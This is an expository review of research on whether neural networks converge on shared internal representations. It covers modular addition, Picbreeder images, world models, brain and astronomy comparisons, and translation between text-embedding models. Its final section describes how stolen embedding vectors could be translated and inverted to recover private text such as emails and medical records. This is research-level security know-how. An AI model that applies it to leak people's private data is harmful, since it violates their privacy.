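Similarly, in the general two-layer case, robustness to input noise restricts the overall function but leaves the hidden representations of the training inputs nearly arbitrary, while robustness to weight noise determines them up to rotation or reflection. Good performance on new data does not determine them, since the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include some with arbitrary representations. This weakens the argument that networks converge because any network that generalises well must have found the right representation.

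Braun and colleagues found similar results in the digit networks. They took networks from eight random initialisations and expanded them in ways that preserved their outputs. With almost no noise in the weights, the expanded networks had the same test error as the originals. As the noise increased, networks with rescaled or useless extra units got worse faster than the originals. Duplicated units did less harm because the copies partly averaged out the noise.

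However, "simple" can mean several things. Braun and colleagues compared a penalty on the weights of both layers with a penalty on the hidden activations and the second layer's weights. Each leads to a unique set of distances, but the two sets differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. In the hierarchy task, the penalty on activations gave distances that reflected only the hierarchy, while the penalty on weights gave distances that also reflected accidental similarities between the inputs. Two research groups using different penalties could therefore train networks on the same task, each reach the single best solution under its penalty, and still get different representations.

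This also affects what a high similarity score means. When Braun and colleagues used one network's hidden activations to predict another's, how well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 position paper by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, casts doubt on whether ordinary training favours solutions that are simple in the way people hope. They compared networks that each draw a single image. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The network's whole behaviour is therefore one picture, and each hidden unit's activations form another picture that researchers can inspect.

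One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favourites from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and structure of the networks that produced the chosen images to make the next generation. There was no target image, and a visitor who started with an egg could end up with a teapot. One line of descent led to a network that produced a roughly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave a copy of that design new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two skulls look identical.

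The two networks' hidden units differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and particular units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. It uses only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of what look like irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways.

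Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one shared part could do, and entangled because a change to one feature disturbs others. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well those models generalise and learn.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looked disordered only because its units were the wrong coordinates to examine, in which case the two networks could be alike up to a linear map. They plotted the main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, and the trained networks remained disordered with a more standard activation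 function.

The comparison is convincing for these images, but it is weak evidence about language models, because the networks are tiny, each learns one picture, and the training data cover every input it will ever receive. The bred networks are also notable finds from a huge search guided by human taste. Most importantly for premise 4, the comparison is between a bred network and a trained one. It shows that different search methods can lead to different solutions, but not that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ from each other, since both could be fractured in the same way.

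As evidence about larger models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added small numbers of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time when the same numbers counted chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for different objects would explain this, but the test measures only outputs, so other explanations are possible. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may disappear in larger models, but argue that the underlying fracture could remain.

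### Two ways to add around a circle

Modular addition is a better test of whether trained networks find the same solution, because researchers have trained many networks on it and worked out in detail how the networks solve it. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by $n$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Many of the experiments use $n = 59$, which gives 3,481 possible questions.

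Trained networks place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number $a$ has the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/n$, where the frequency $f$ is the number of turns around the circle in counting from 0 to $n$. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from such circles.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

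$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

$$\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\; \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right).$$

A later layer then doubles the angle to recover $\theta_a + \theta_b$. This can be done without multiplication, using only absolute values, which ordinary network layers can compute easily.

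The difference shows up in the score for each possible answer $c$. In the formulas that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give for one frequency, the clock's score is $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, while the pizza's is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

Both are highest for the right answer, but the pizza's signal is weak when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. With $n = 59$ and $f = 1$, the extra factor is only 0.03 for two numbers 29 apart. With $f = 2$, it is above 0.99 for the same pair, so a second circle can provide a strong signal where the first one is weak.

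Zhong and colleagues linked a network's algorithm to its design. Transformers that could learn how much each input position should draw on the others seemed to use the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, equal weights for this step used the pizza algorithm. Some networks seemed to use both. This looked like a clear counterexample to convergence, since a small design change led to a different algorithm for the same task.

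In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists.

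In the trained networks, each unit responds to numbers that are close together on one of the circles. These numbers work similarly to remainder classes, though they don't match them exactly. Many wrong answers score high on one circle, but only the right answer scores high on all of them.

McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many circles this takes. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than a share $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, when

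$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For a margin of 10% and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$, and seven for $n = 590$. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. This was true of the supposed clocks, the supposed pizzas and the simpler designs.

A second study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), found that even the lower-level difference between clock and pizza was mostly absent. The researchers grouped the first-layer units by frequency and looked at the shape each group's activations formed over all pairs of inputs. Both kinds of transformer produced the filled disc expected of the pizza, and two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The same was true of a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had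 trained and released. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds had very similar statistics, with small but significant differences. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its first-layer representation is a torus, the surface of a ring, which in this form needs four dimensions. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but it loses information. For example, 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 share a point on the disc but have separate points on the torus. They therefore suggest that networks may learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it, which is a weaker claim than saying that all networks learn the same representation.

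### How the level of description changes the verdict

Whether these networks have found the same solution depends on how abstractly one describes it. Described abstractly, they all combine evidence from several circles. A more detailed description separates the two transformers, which share the disc, from the side-by-side network, which has the torus. The differences grow with further detail, because networks can use different frequencies.

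Suppose one network has a single circle with frequency 1 and another has one with frequency 29, again with $n = 59$. The nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 58 in the first network, and 2 and 57 in the second, because two steps of 29 make 58, one short of a full turn. The networks share no neighbours for any other number either, so their neighbour overlap with $k = 2$ is zero. But relabelling the numbers makes the two circles identical, and both networks would use the same procedure. McCracken and colleagues use such a relabelling to compare units with different frequencies.

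The number of circles can differ too. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a separate on-off signal learns about $n/2$ frequencies, or 29 for $n = 59$. A network that can learn its own vectors for the numbers, or has more layers, learns far fewer. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but do not know why it happens.

A very abstract description would make agreement trivial, since any two networks that always give the right sum both "add the numbers". McCracken and colleagues avoid this problem because their algorithm has testable consequences, such as how many frequencies networks need and which numbers make a unit respond. Their description may be at the right level for understanding how a new network adds, but it is too abstract for moving a component between networks. A layer that reads frequency 1 would not work on a circle with frequency 29 without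 a suitable map. The evidence also comes from a single task with an unusually regular structure.

### Learning to predict the results of actions

Predicting what an action will do could allow fewer solutions than labelling photographs, because the network has to keep whatever affects the outcome. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned camera images into vectors, and a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the next vectors. The transformer design was the same in every model, while the vision networks were four sizes of DINOv2, two other vision transformers (SigLIP and MAE) and a convolutional network (ResNet). The models learned five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and moving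 a rope.

Li and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor built on the smallest DINOv2. Over ten passes through the training data, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference in most tasks. After one pass, similarity was usually lower in the predictors' internal vectors than in the vision networks' outputs, but it often rose again with further training. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks over the same period, so the later rise seems to come from learning the prediction task rather than being simply inherited from the vision networks.

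The ResNet predictor remained dissimilar to the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers, but their experiment can't isolate that cause, because ResNet also doesn't supply its features in the same patch-by-patch form and its model was much worse at planning. It succeeded 26% of the time in a task that required pushing an object into place, compared with 68–90% for the others. With more training, up to about 50 passes, similarity between the models rose, fell or stayed level, depending on the model and task.

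The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks to connect them. In the maze, the stitched models succeeded in 72–90% of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, models stitched from the DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded in 62% or 64% of attempts, depending on the order, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. When the first three layers came from the MAE predictor, success fell to 2% or less, although the MAE model on its own succeeded more than half the time. The connecting networks were nonlinear, so even the good results do not show that a linear map would be enough.

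This is moderate evidence that a shared prediction task makes internal representations more alike, at least among models with the same predictor design and similar kinds of vision network. It does not show that the models are converging on a single solution. The theory is consistent with either outcome, since Cifuentes proved that machines with the same behaviour have a common simplest form only under certain restrictions on their internal states.

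### When solutions narrow and when they multiply

Training narrows the range of solutions most when the outputs a model must produce carry a lot of information. Graded probabilities on many varied questions constrain a network more than correct labels on a few, and they can make some internal quantities linearly readable. Fixing the distances between inputs also requires a penalty on the representation itself, such as one from weight decay or from sensitivity to noise in the weights. The penalty must be the same across models, or each may arrange the inputs differently.

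A network can solve a task in more ways when it has spare units and its inputs contain information the task does not use. The same is true when parts of the solution are interchangeable, as the frequencies are in modular addition. The network then needs a few of these parts but no particular ones, so which ones it learns can depend on chance. More training would not necessarily make two such networks more alike, because each already solves the task well.

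Large language models meet some conditions that favor a shared solution and some that work against it. They predict probabilities for highly varied text, and developers commonly train them with weight decay. But they are very wide, and they differ in design, data and training settings. We can't tell from the results on small networks which effects are stronger in large models. We can reasonably expect large models to agree on information that strongly affects their predictions, but it is much less safe to assume that they store it in the same geometry or use it in the same way.

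## Other causes of similarity, and whether agreement shows truth

Premise 5 of the argument holds that no rival cause explains the similarity between models as well as a common optimum does. There are at least five such rivals, and each leads to a prediction that a common optimum does not:

| Possible cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Similarity falls when models learn from different data, even if they perform equally well |
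| Shared architecture | Similarity appears in poor models too, and falls between good models of different designs |
| Training on another model's outputs | A model resembles its source more than it resembles equally good models with other origins |
| Developers copying what works | Good models made by an unusual method stand apart from the rest |
| Hardware that favours certain designs | Systems that run on something else, such as brains, stand apart |

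The effects of copying and hardware are hard to test directly, because no one can rerun the history of the field with different chips. Copying is also hard to separate, even in principle, from a search for good solutions. If developers copy a design because it performs better, they are part of that search, though it may stop at a design that is merely good enough.

### How much one case of similarity is worth

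Similarity supports a common optimum only to the extent that it would be less likely without one. With invented numbers, suppose two models would turn out similar with a probability of 0.9 if there is a common optimum, and with a probability of 0.8 if there is none but they share their training data. Seeing the similarity then multiplies the odds of a common optimum by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.8} = 1.125.$$

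Someone who initially gave a common optimum a 50% chance would end at about 53%. If the models instead shared no data, and had only a 0.2 probability of being similar without a common optimum, the same observation would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, raising 50% to about 82%.

Adding more pairs of models doesn't help much if they all share a cause of similarity. Ten pairs trained on the same web pages don't multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, because the shared pages would tend to make all ten pairs similar at once. Finding that two models differ cuts the odds to an eighth of what they were (0.1/0.8) if the models share no data, but only to half (0.1/0.2) if they do.

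### Changing the data and the task

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied two of the shared causes in small image classifiers, image-generating networks and language models. They compared only pairs of models with the same architecture.

In the first experiment, both models learned the same categories from the same amount of data, and the researchers varied the share of examples the two training sets had in common from none to all. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every setting, even on kinds of data neither model had seen in training. The main exceptions were among the image-generating networks.

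This is what the data explanation predicts, but models can share data either by training on the same examples or by training on different examples from the same collection. In these experiments, even the models with no examples in common were trained on the same collection. With enough examples, both training sets would have nearly the same statistics, and if those statistics determine a common optimum, overlap in individual examples should stop mattering. The datasets here were fairly small, so a network could learn the quirks of its own sample. The experiments therefore show that sharing individual examples can make small models more alike, but they don't show how much of the similarity between large models comes from shared web pages.

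To vary the task without changing the data, Li and colleagues made a set of images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest overlap between tasks, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the next level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned all three. CKA rose with the overlap, as expected from Huh and colleagues' argument about shared tasks. However, each network's task also grew from 8 or 10 categories to 800. Some of the rise could therefore come from learning more attributes, whether or not the other network learned the same ones.

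The researchers also used mutual information to measure how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about CKA. It was 0.360 when only the data varied, 0.566 when only the task varied and 0.747 when both did. Comparing these figures doesn't show which cause matters most, because they come from different datasets and models. Mutual information also doesn't show whether CKA rises or falls as overlap increases. In two of the experiments behind the highest figure, CKA on familiar kinds of images fell as the overlap rose.

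### Networks built on different principles

Transformers use attention to draw directly on earlier words. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the text in order and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. The two designs perform similarly on many language tasks, so comparing them tests whether language models are alike because they share an architecture.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the transformers Pythia and Falcon with the state-space models Mamba and FalconMamba. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the activations, while in the state-space models the variation was spread far more evenly across directions. In Jamba2, a hybrid model, the dominance of one direction increased after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed. This is good evidence that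 attention causes the difference, since both kinds of layer were trained together in one network and different training data can't explain the contrast.

The finer structure was much more alike. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz recorded the representations of 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and found high neighbour overlap between transformers and state-space models at similar depths. They also computed CKA after rescaling each model's space so that its representations of general text varied equally in all directions. The score was low on general text but considerably higher on sentences about one type of fact, such as people's occupations. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier work by Wang and colleagues also found broadly matching features in a small Mamba model and Pythia.

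Architecture therefore explains some of the overall geometry, but agreement about neighbours persists despite a large difference in design. Overlapping training text could still cause that agreement, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did not vary the training data. They also chose models that divide text into the same tokens, which makes the comparison cleaner but gives the models one more thing in common.

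The agreement also appears early in training. After 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's well, whereas some measures of Pythia's overall geometry took about 25% of training to settle. A language model still has a great deal to learn at 4%, so agreement this early probably reflects things that are easy to learn from any large body of text, such as which words occur in similar contexts. That makes it weaker evidence that the most capable models are approaching a common optimum.

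### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. If two students of the same teacher are similar, the obvious explanation is that both were trained to imitate it.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) found signs of this effect when they compared eleven families of models on observations of galaxies. One family, DINOv3, consists of vision models distilled from a single teacher with about seven billion weights. Larger students generally had higher neighbour overlap with the teacher but lower average overlap with models from other families. They predicted the galaxies' physical properties as well as the smaller students or better, so they were not simply worse models.

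In the other families, overlap rose with size in 51 of 69 comparisons, while in DINOv3 it rose in only 9 of 27. This would be expected if students inherit their teacher's particular way of arranging things. If all good models were approaching one arrangement, better students should have moved closer to the other good models too. The evidence is not conclusive, because the DINOv3 models also differ from the others in training data and methods, and the researchers did not train comparable models without a teacher.

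### What brains can rule out

If networks and brains represent things alike, shared hardware and copied designs can't be the whole explanation, because brains don't run on computer chips and no developer designed them. But networks could also come to resemble brains because language models learn from text that people wrote, vision models learn from photographs that people took, and developers often try to match human performance.

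*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. Most gave a person and a model the same material, fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the scan, and measured how well the map predicted new scans. The review concludes that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, in line with the Platonic hypothesis.

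The studies are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. Antonello and colleagues found that prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a linear map more features to predict from. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure to language, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. As models got better still at predicting words, the match did not improve. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models and brains keep getting closer as models improve.

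The linear map is also a lenient test, because it runs in only one direction. A model can pass it and still arrange its inputs quite differently from the brain.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models from five families that learn from EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. The models processed EEG recordings from six people who had watched the same 180 minutes of a television comedy. The researchers scored each model by how well a linear readout of its representation predicted standard properties of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands.

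The researchers estimated the chance level by shifting one series of representations in time relative to the other, which kept each series smooth but broke the match between them. Ordinary shuffling would have set this level too low, because successive moments of a recording resemble each other. All 78 pairs of models from different families scored above chance on neighbour overlap, and 75 did on CKA. Within families, models with better readouts were more similar to models from other families on both measures, but size did not consistently predict similarity.

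These results show that separately developed EEG models agree, but all the models received the same recordings, which is the most obvious possible cause of the agreement. The measure of quality may also partly explain the trend. Two models that both preserve simple properties of a signal, such as its power, will be alike in that respect even if they have learned nothing deeper about the brain.

Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG models with vision models that processed the video and language models that processed descriptions of the scenes. EEG models with better readouts had higher CKA with language models, but their neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend. This is the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between pictures and captions. In one comparison with a vision model, raw overlap rose with the size of the EEG model, but overlap after the time shift rose too, leaving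 no consistent gain. With six participants and one television series, the study can't establish whether brain recordings and language models converge in their overall geometry.

### Galaxies as an outside check

Comparing models only with one another can't show whether what they agree on is true. Astronomers have an outside reference, because they observe the same galaxies with different instruments and also estimate the galaxies' physical properties.

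Borrell and colleagues used images of 45,000 galaxies, each photographed by both a ground-based telescope and the James Webb Space Telescope. They fitted linear probes to predict three properties from each model's representations: redshift (how much the galaxy's light has been stretched, which indicates its distance), the total mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars relative to that mass. Larger models generally did better, even though most of the models had learned from everyday photographs, or from photographs and text, with little or no astronomy. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.51 for the Webb images and 0.59 for the ground-based ones.

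Models that predicted the physical properties better also had more neighbours in common. For models of adjacent sizes within a family, the correlation between neighbour overlap and accuracy was 0.68 to 0.72, while CKA showed no significant trend. Across families, the correlation for overlap was weaker, at 0.43 to 0.46. The researchers had left DINOv3 out of these tests after finding that it behaved differently, so the link is probably less general than it appears from these figures.

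Borrell and colleagues tested whether physical information contributed to the similarity in 21 pairs of models with different architectures. When they removed the directions that the probes used, both neighbour overlap and CKA fell in every pair. Removing random directions did not have this effect. The similarity therefore depends at least partly on information about the galaxies' physical properties.

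Most of these comparisons involve a shared cause. The image models were trained on broadly similar photographs, and the tests between telescopes used the same network for both pictures of a galaxy. The strongest test compared image models with Specformer, a network trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Although the two kinds of network had different training data and very different inputs, image models that predicted the physical properties better had higher overlap with Specformer. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to the case above in which similarity multiplies the odds by 4.5. But it comes from a single spectral model, and the overlap may be small even though it rises.

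Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), including several of the same researchers, then tested whether this kind of agreement is useful in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. They examined every layer of 36 models on pairs of observations of the same galaxies, and neighbour overlap was above chance in all 139 comparisons. They also fitted a probe to predict redshift from a network's representations of one survey's images, and applied it unchanged to the same network's representations of another survey's images. Within a survey, the average $R^2$ was 0.503. Between surveys, $R^2$ was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average redshift.

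$R^2$ can be negative even when two sets of representations encode redshift in related ways. If a probe's predictions were all too high by exactly 1.5 standard deviations of the true redshifts, $R^2$ would be $1 - 1.5^2 = -1.25$, yet subtracting that constant would make every prediction correct. Duraphe and colleagues allowed no such correction because they wanted to know whether the representations were interchangeable without one.

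Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that agreement reflects physics. They used regression to remove the effects of brightness, colour and redshift from the representations, and most of the neighbour overlap remained. These properties therefore explain little of the agreement, as far as the regression captured them. Agreement was also no stronger among larger models once the researchers accounted for architecture and representation width. Together, the two astronomy studies suggest that physical properties contribute to the similarity between models, but that high overlap is a poor guide to whether a model has captured any particular property.

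### From agreement to reality

Astronomers estimate a galaxy's mass by fitting theoretical models to its brightness at many wavelengths, so even this outside check compares the networks with the best human account of galaxies rather than with direct measurements. Philosophers of science have long debated whether such accounts are getting closer to the truth.

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on a true account of the world. The main argument for this view is that the success of scientific theories would otherwise be hard to explain. The usual objection is that theories can succeed for a long time and still be wrong. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and the theory explained much about how objects warm and cool. Language models trained only on chemistry books from that period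 would probably agree about caloric, even though no such fluid exists.

The same problem arises in Huh and colleagues' derivation, in which the best representation reproduces PMI, a measure of how often events occur together compared with chance. A model can learn PMI only from records, and people don't record events evenly.

Suppose hospitals are no busier at full moon, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a busy night and a full moon is zero in the world. If people mention the two together twice as often as chance would predict, their PMI in the text is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Every model that learns the text perfectly will arrive at 0.69, and more text of the same kind won't change that. Comparing these models with one trained on another kind of record would reveal the error only if that record didn't have the same bias. Photographs might well have it, if people were more likely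 to photograph a crowded waiting room when the moon was full.

*Reality and Practice* (2026) makes this point about the hypothesis as a whole. It accepts the evidence that models converge and the use of kernels to measure convergence. But it argues that the mathematics concerns only relations among inputs and how often things occur together, and that neither requires an ideal object behind the data.

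The paper offers an alternative based on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He argued that the members of a category such as "game" need not share a defining feature and may be linked only by overlapping resemblances. On this reading, pictures and words match because people use them together in activities that the physical world constrains, and models converge on the current state of that shared practice. Because practices change, the representation that models converge on should change too.

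This reading fits models of pictures and captions well, because people decide what to photograph and how to describe it. It less naturally explains why image models and a spectral model agree about galaxies. Astronomers choose which galaxies to observe and how to process the data, but those choices don't determine how a galaxy's spectrum is related to its shape. The reading does allow for physical constraints, which probably explain most of the agreement in astronomy.

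Landau and Keren raise a different difficulty about what a representation is about, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents dogs, its response to the horse is an error, but if it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", there is no error. The correlation between the state and its causes is the same either way. Even if a second model has a perfectly matching state, their agreement doesn't settle what either state represents.

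One response is that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it to do. If later processing uses the state to find dogs and fails when the input is a horse, there is a reason to call the state's response to the horse an error. Some philosophers hold that such functions come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which learning from feedback can also give a state a function. On that account, researchers would have to trace how a network uses its representations, as well as measure how similar they are to another network's.

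The disjunction problem differs from the inflated similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found, though Landau and Keren see those scores as a practical instance of it. Inflated scores are a statistical error that more data or a correction for chance can reduce, but the disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data and perfect measurements.

### How much Huh and colleagues claimed

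Several of these objections are much weaker if "a statistical model of reality" is meant literally. Huh and colleagues define it as a representation of the probability distribution over the events that generate the data, and they present PMI as only one candidate for the form of that representation. They say an event can be any variable that labels observations, "with no further physical meaning", and suggest that the distribution itself could be the Platonic reality. On this reading, they claimed only a statistic about what occurs together, so they can accept that the mathematics yields nothing more.

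Ramidi and Scharp still find the phrase "statistical model of reality" unclear after this explanation, and they find the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. The definition is clear enough in the idealised world of the derivation, but it doesn't settle whether real models learn the distribution of the world or of people's records. The derivation treats the two as the same because it assumes that observations lose no information. This is an assumption about the data, so agreement between models can't confirm it.

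Huh and colleagues predict that larger models will make fewer false statements. This does not follow from the modest reading alone, because it also requires the training data to be a full and varied record of the world. Otherwise, a better statistical model of human records would reproduce common human mistakes more faithfully. Agreement between models would then be a reason to trust them only on subjects where their sources are unlikely to share the same errors.

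## Moving features, probes and embeddings between models

Agreement between models can be useful even if it isn't evidence of truth. Researchers can take something that works in one model, such as a probe or a direction that makes its answers more cheerful, and try it in another. If it still works after a simple conversion, the two models share at least the structure it relies on, whatever the reason.

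Converting one model's representations into another's can also create the similarity that researchers are trying to detect. This is a particular risk when they fit a linear map on paired examples (the representations of the same texts in both models), because a linear map can match almost any two sets of representations when there are fewer texts than units. A rotation is a much stricter test because it can't change distances. Success without pairs, or without any fitted map, is also stronger evidence that the representations were already similar.

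### Using the vectors unchanged

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. They took a passage's vector from one model, found the nearest of 8,192 vectors from another model, and counted how often the two belonged to the same passage. Without converting the vectors, they found the right match 99–100% of the time among the models GTE, E5 and Stella, but almost never between any of these and GTR or Granite.

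GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on BERT, an older language model, while GTR and Granite are built on two other models. The first three probably started from the same pretrained BERT weights and kept BERT's coordinate system through later training, so success in moving embeddings between them is evidence of a shared starting point rather than convergence. Testing for convergence requires pairs built on different models.

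An older method also avoids fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If $E$ is the model and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation of $z$ is

$$r(z) = \big[\cos(E(z), E(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(E(z), E(a_k))\big].$$

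Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves these cosines unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation give $z$ the same relative representation. A component that reads relative representations from one model can then read them from the other. The method requires no fitting, but it requires a known correspondence between the two models' anchors. It also fails to the extent that one model stretches the space, since stretching changes angles.

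### Translation without pairs

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' embeddings without known correspondences. It receives a million embeddings from each model, computed from different passages. One set of networks learns to translate, while another learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. The translators are trained to make that distinction harder. This only makes the translated embeddings resemble real ones as a group, so the method also penalizes the translators if, for example, an embedding changes when translated into the other model's space and back, or if translation alters the relations between embeddings.

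Dar (2025) simplified this considerably in *mini-vec2vec*, which learns something close to a rotation:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters of one model to those of the other, choosing the matching under which the similarities between clusters agree best.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, which now serve as anchors. Repeat the whole process 30 times and combine the descriptions.
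4. Pair each embedding with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other model whose descriptions are most like its own, and fit a rotation to these approximate pairs.
5. Translate, match and fit again, many times over.

The table gives the share of passages for which the nearest of the 8,192 candidates was the right one:

| From → to | Unchanged | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → E5 (both BERT) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
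| Granite → GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTR → E5 | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 → GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| Stella → GTR | 0% | 100% | 96% |

This is good evidence that text-embedding models with different ancestors arrange passages in nearly the same shape, because a rotation can't change an arrangement's shape and the method wasn't told which passages matched. Dar's method also takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor and often fails. In one test of vec2vec on unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs for their main results.

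The shapes are not identical, however. After Dar subtracted each model's average vector, the cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is small enough to pick out the right passage because unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. But the two embeddings can still differ considerably in detail.

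Cosines without this subtraction can be very misleading, because all of a model's embeddings share a large common component and even a wrong answer can have a high cosine. When vec2vec translated embeddings from GTR to E5, its translations had an average cosine of 0.83 with the correct embeddings. A standard matching algorithm also scored 0.83 but almost never found the right passage.

Accuracy also fell when the texts changed. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia text and tested it on medical records. When the two models came from different base models, it found the right record in 1–60% of cases, depending on the pair. This is far above chance (about 0.01%). Medical records resemble one another, so telling them apart depends on finer distinctions.

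Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It goes further than the 2024 hypothesis by holding that a translation can be learned without paired examples, but it covers only models with the same objective and kind of data. Results are weaker outside those limits. Translating to or from CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, gave accuracies between 0% and 72%, even though all the inputs were text. Other researchers have matched pictures with text without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues point out that they did so only in restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories.

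### What this means for stored embeddings

Many search systems store embeddings of private documents. Someone who stole only the vectors, without the documents or the model that produced them, could translate the vectors into the space of a model they do have, then apply existing methods for recovering text from that model's embeddings.

Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions leaked information about 80% of the emails. This test was lenient, because a reconstruction counted if it revealed anything at all. The reconstructions were rough, but some contained names, dates or the subject of the message.

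They also ranked 2,673 disease descriptions by how close each was to a translated medical record. Between models with different ancestors, the top ten included a correct description for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation. The gain is modest, and the translated results are far below the 76–100% possible with embeddings from the right model.

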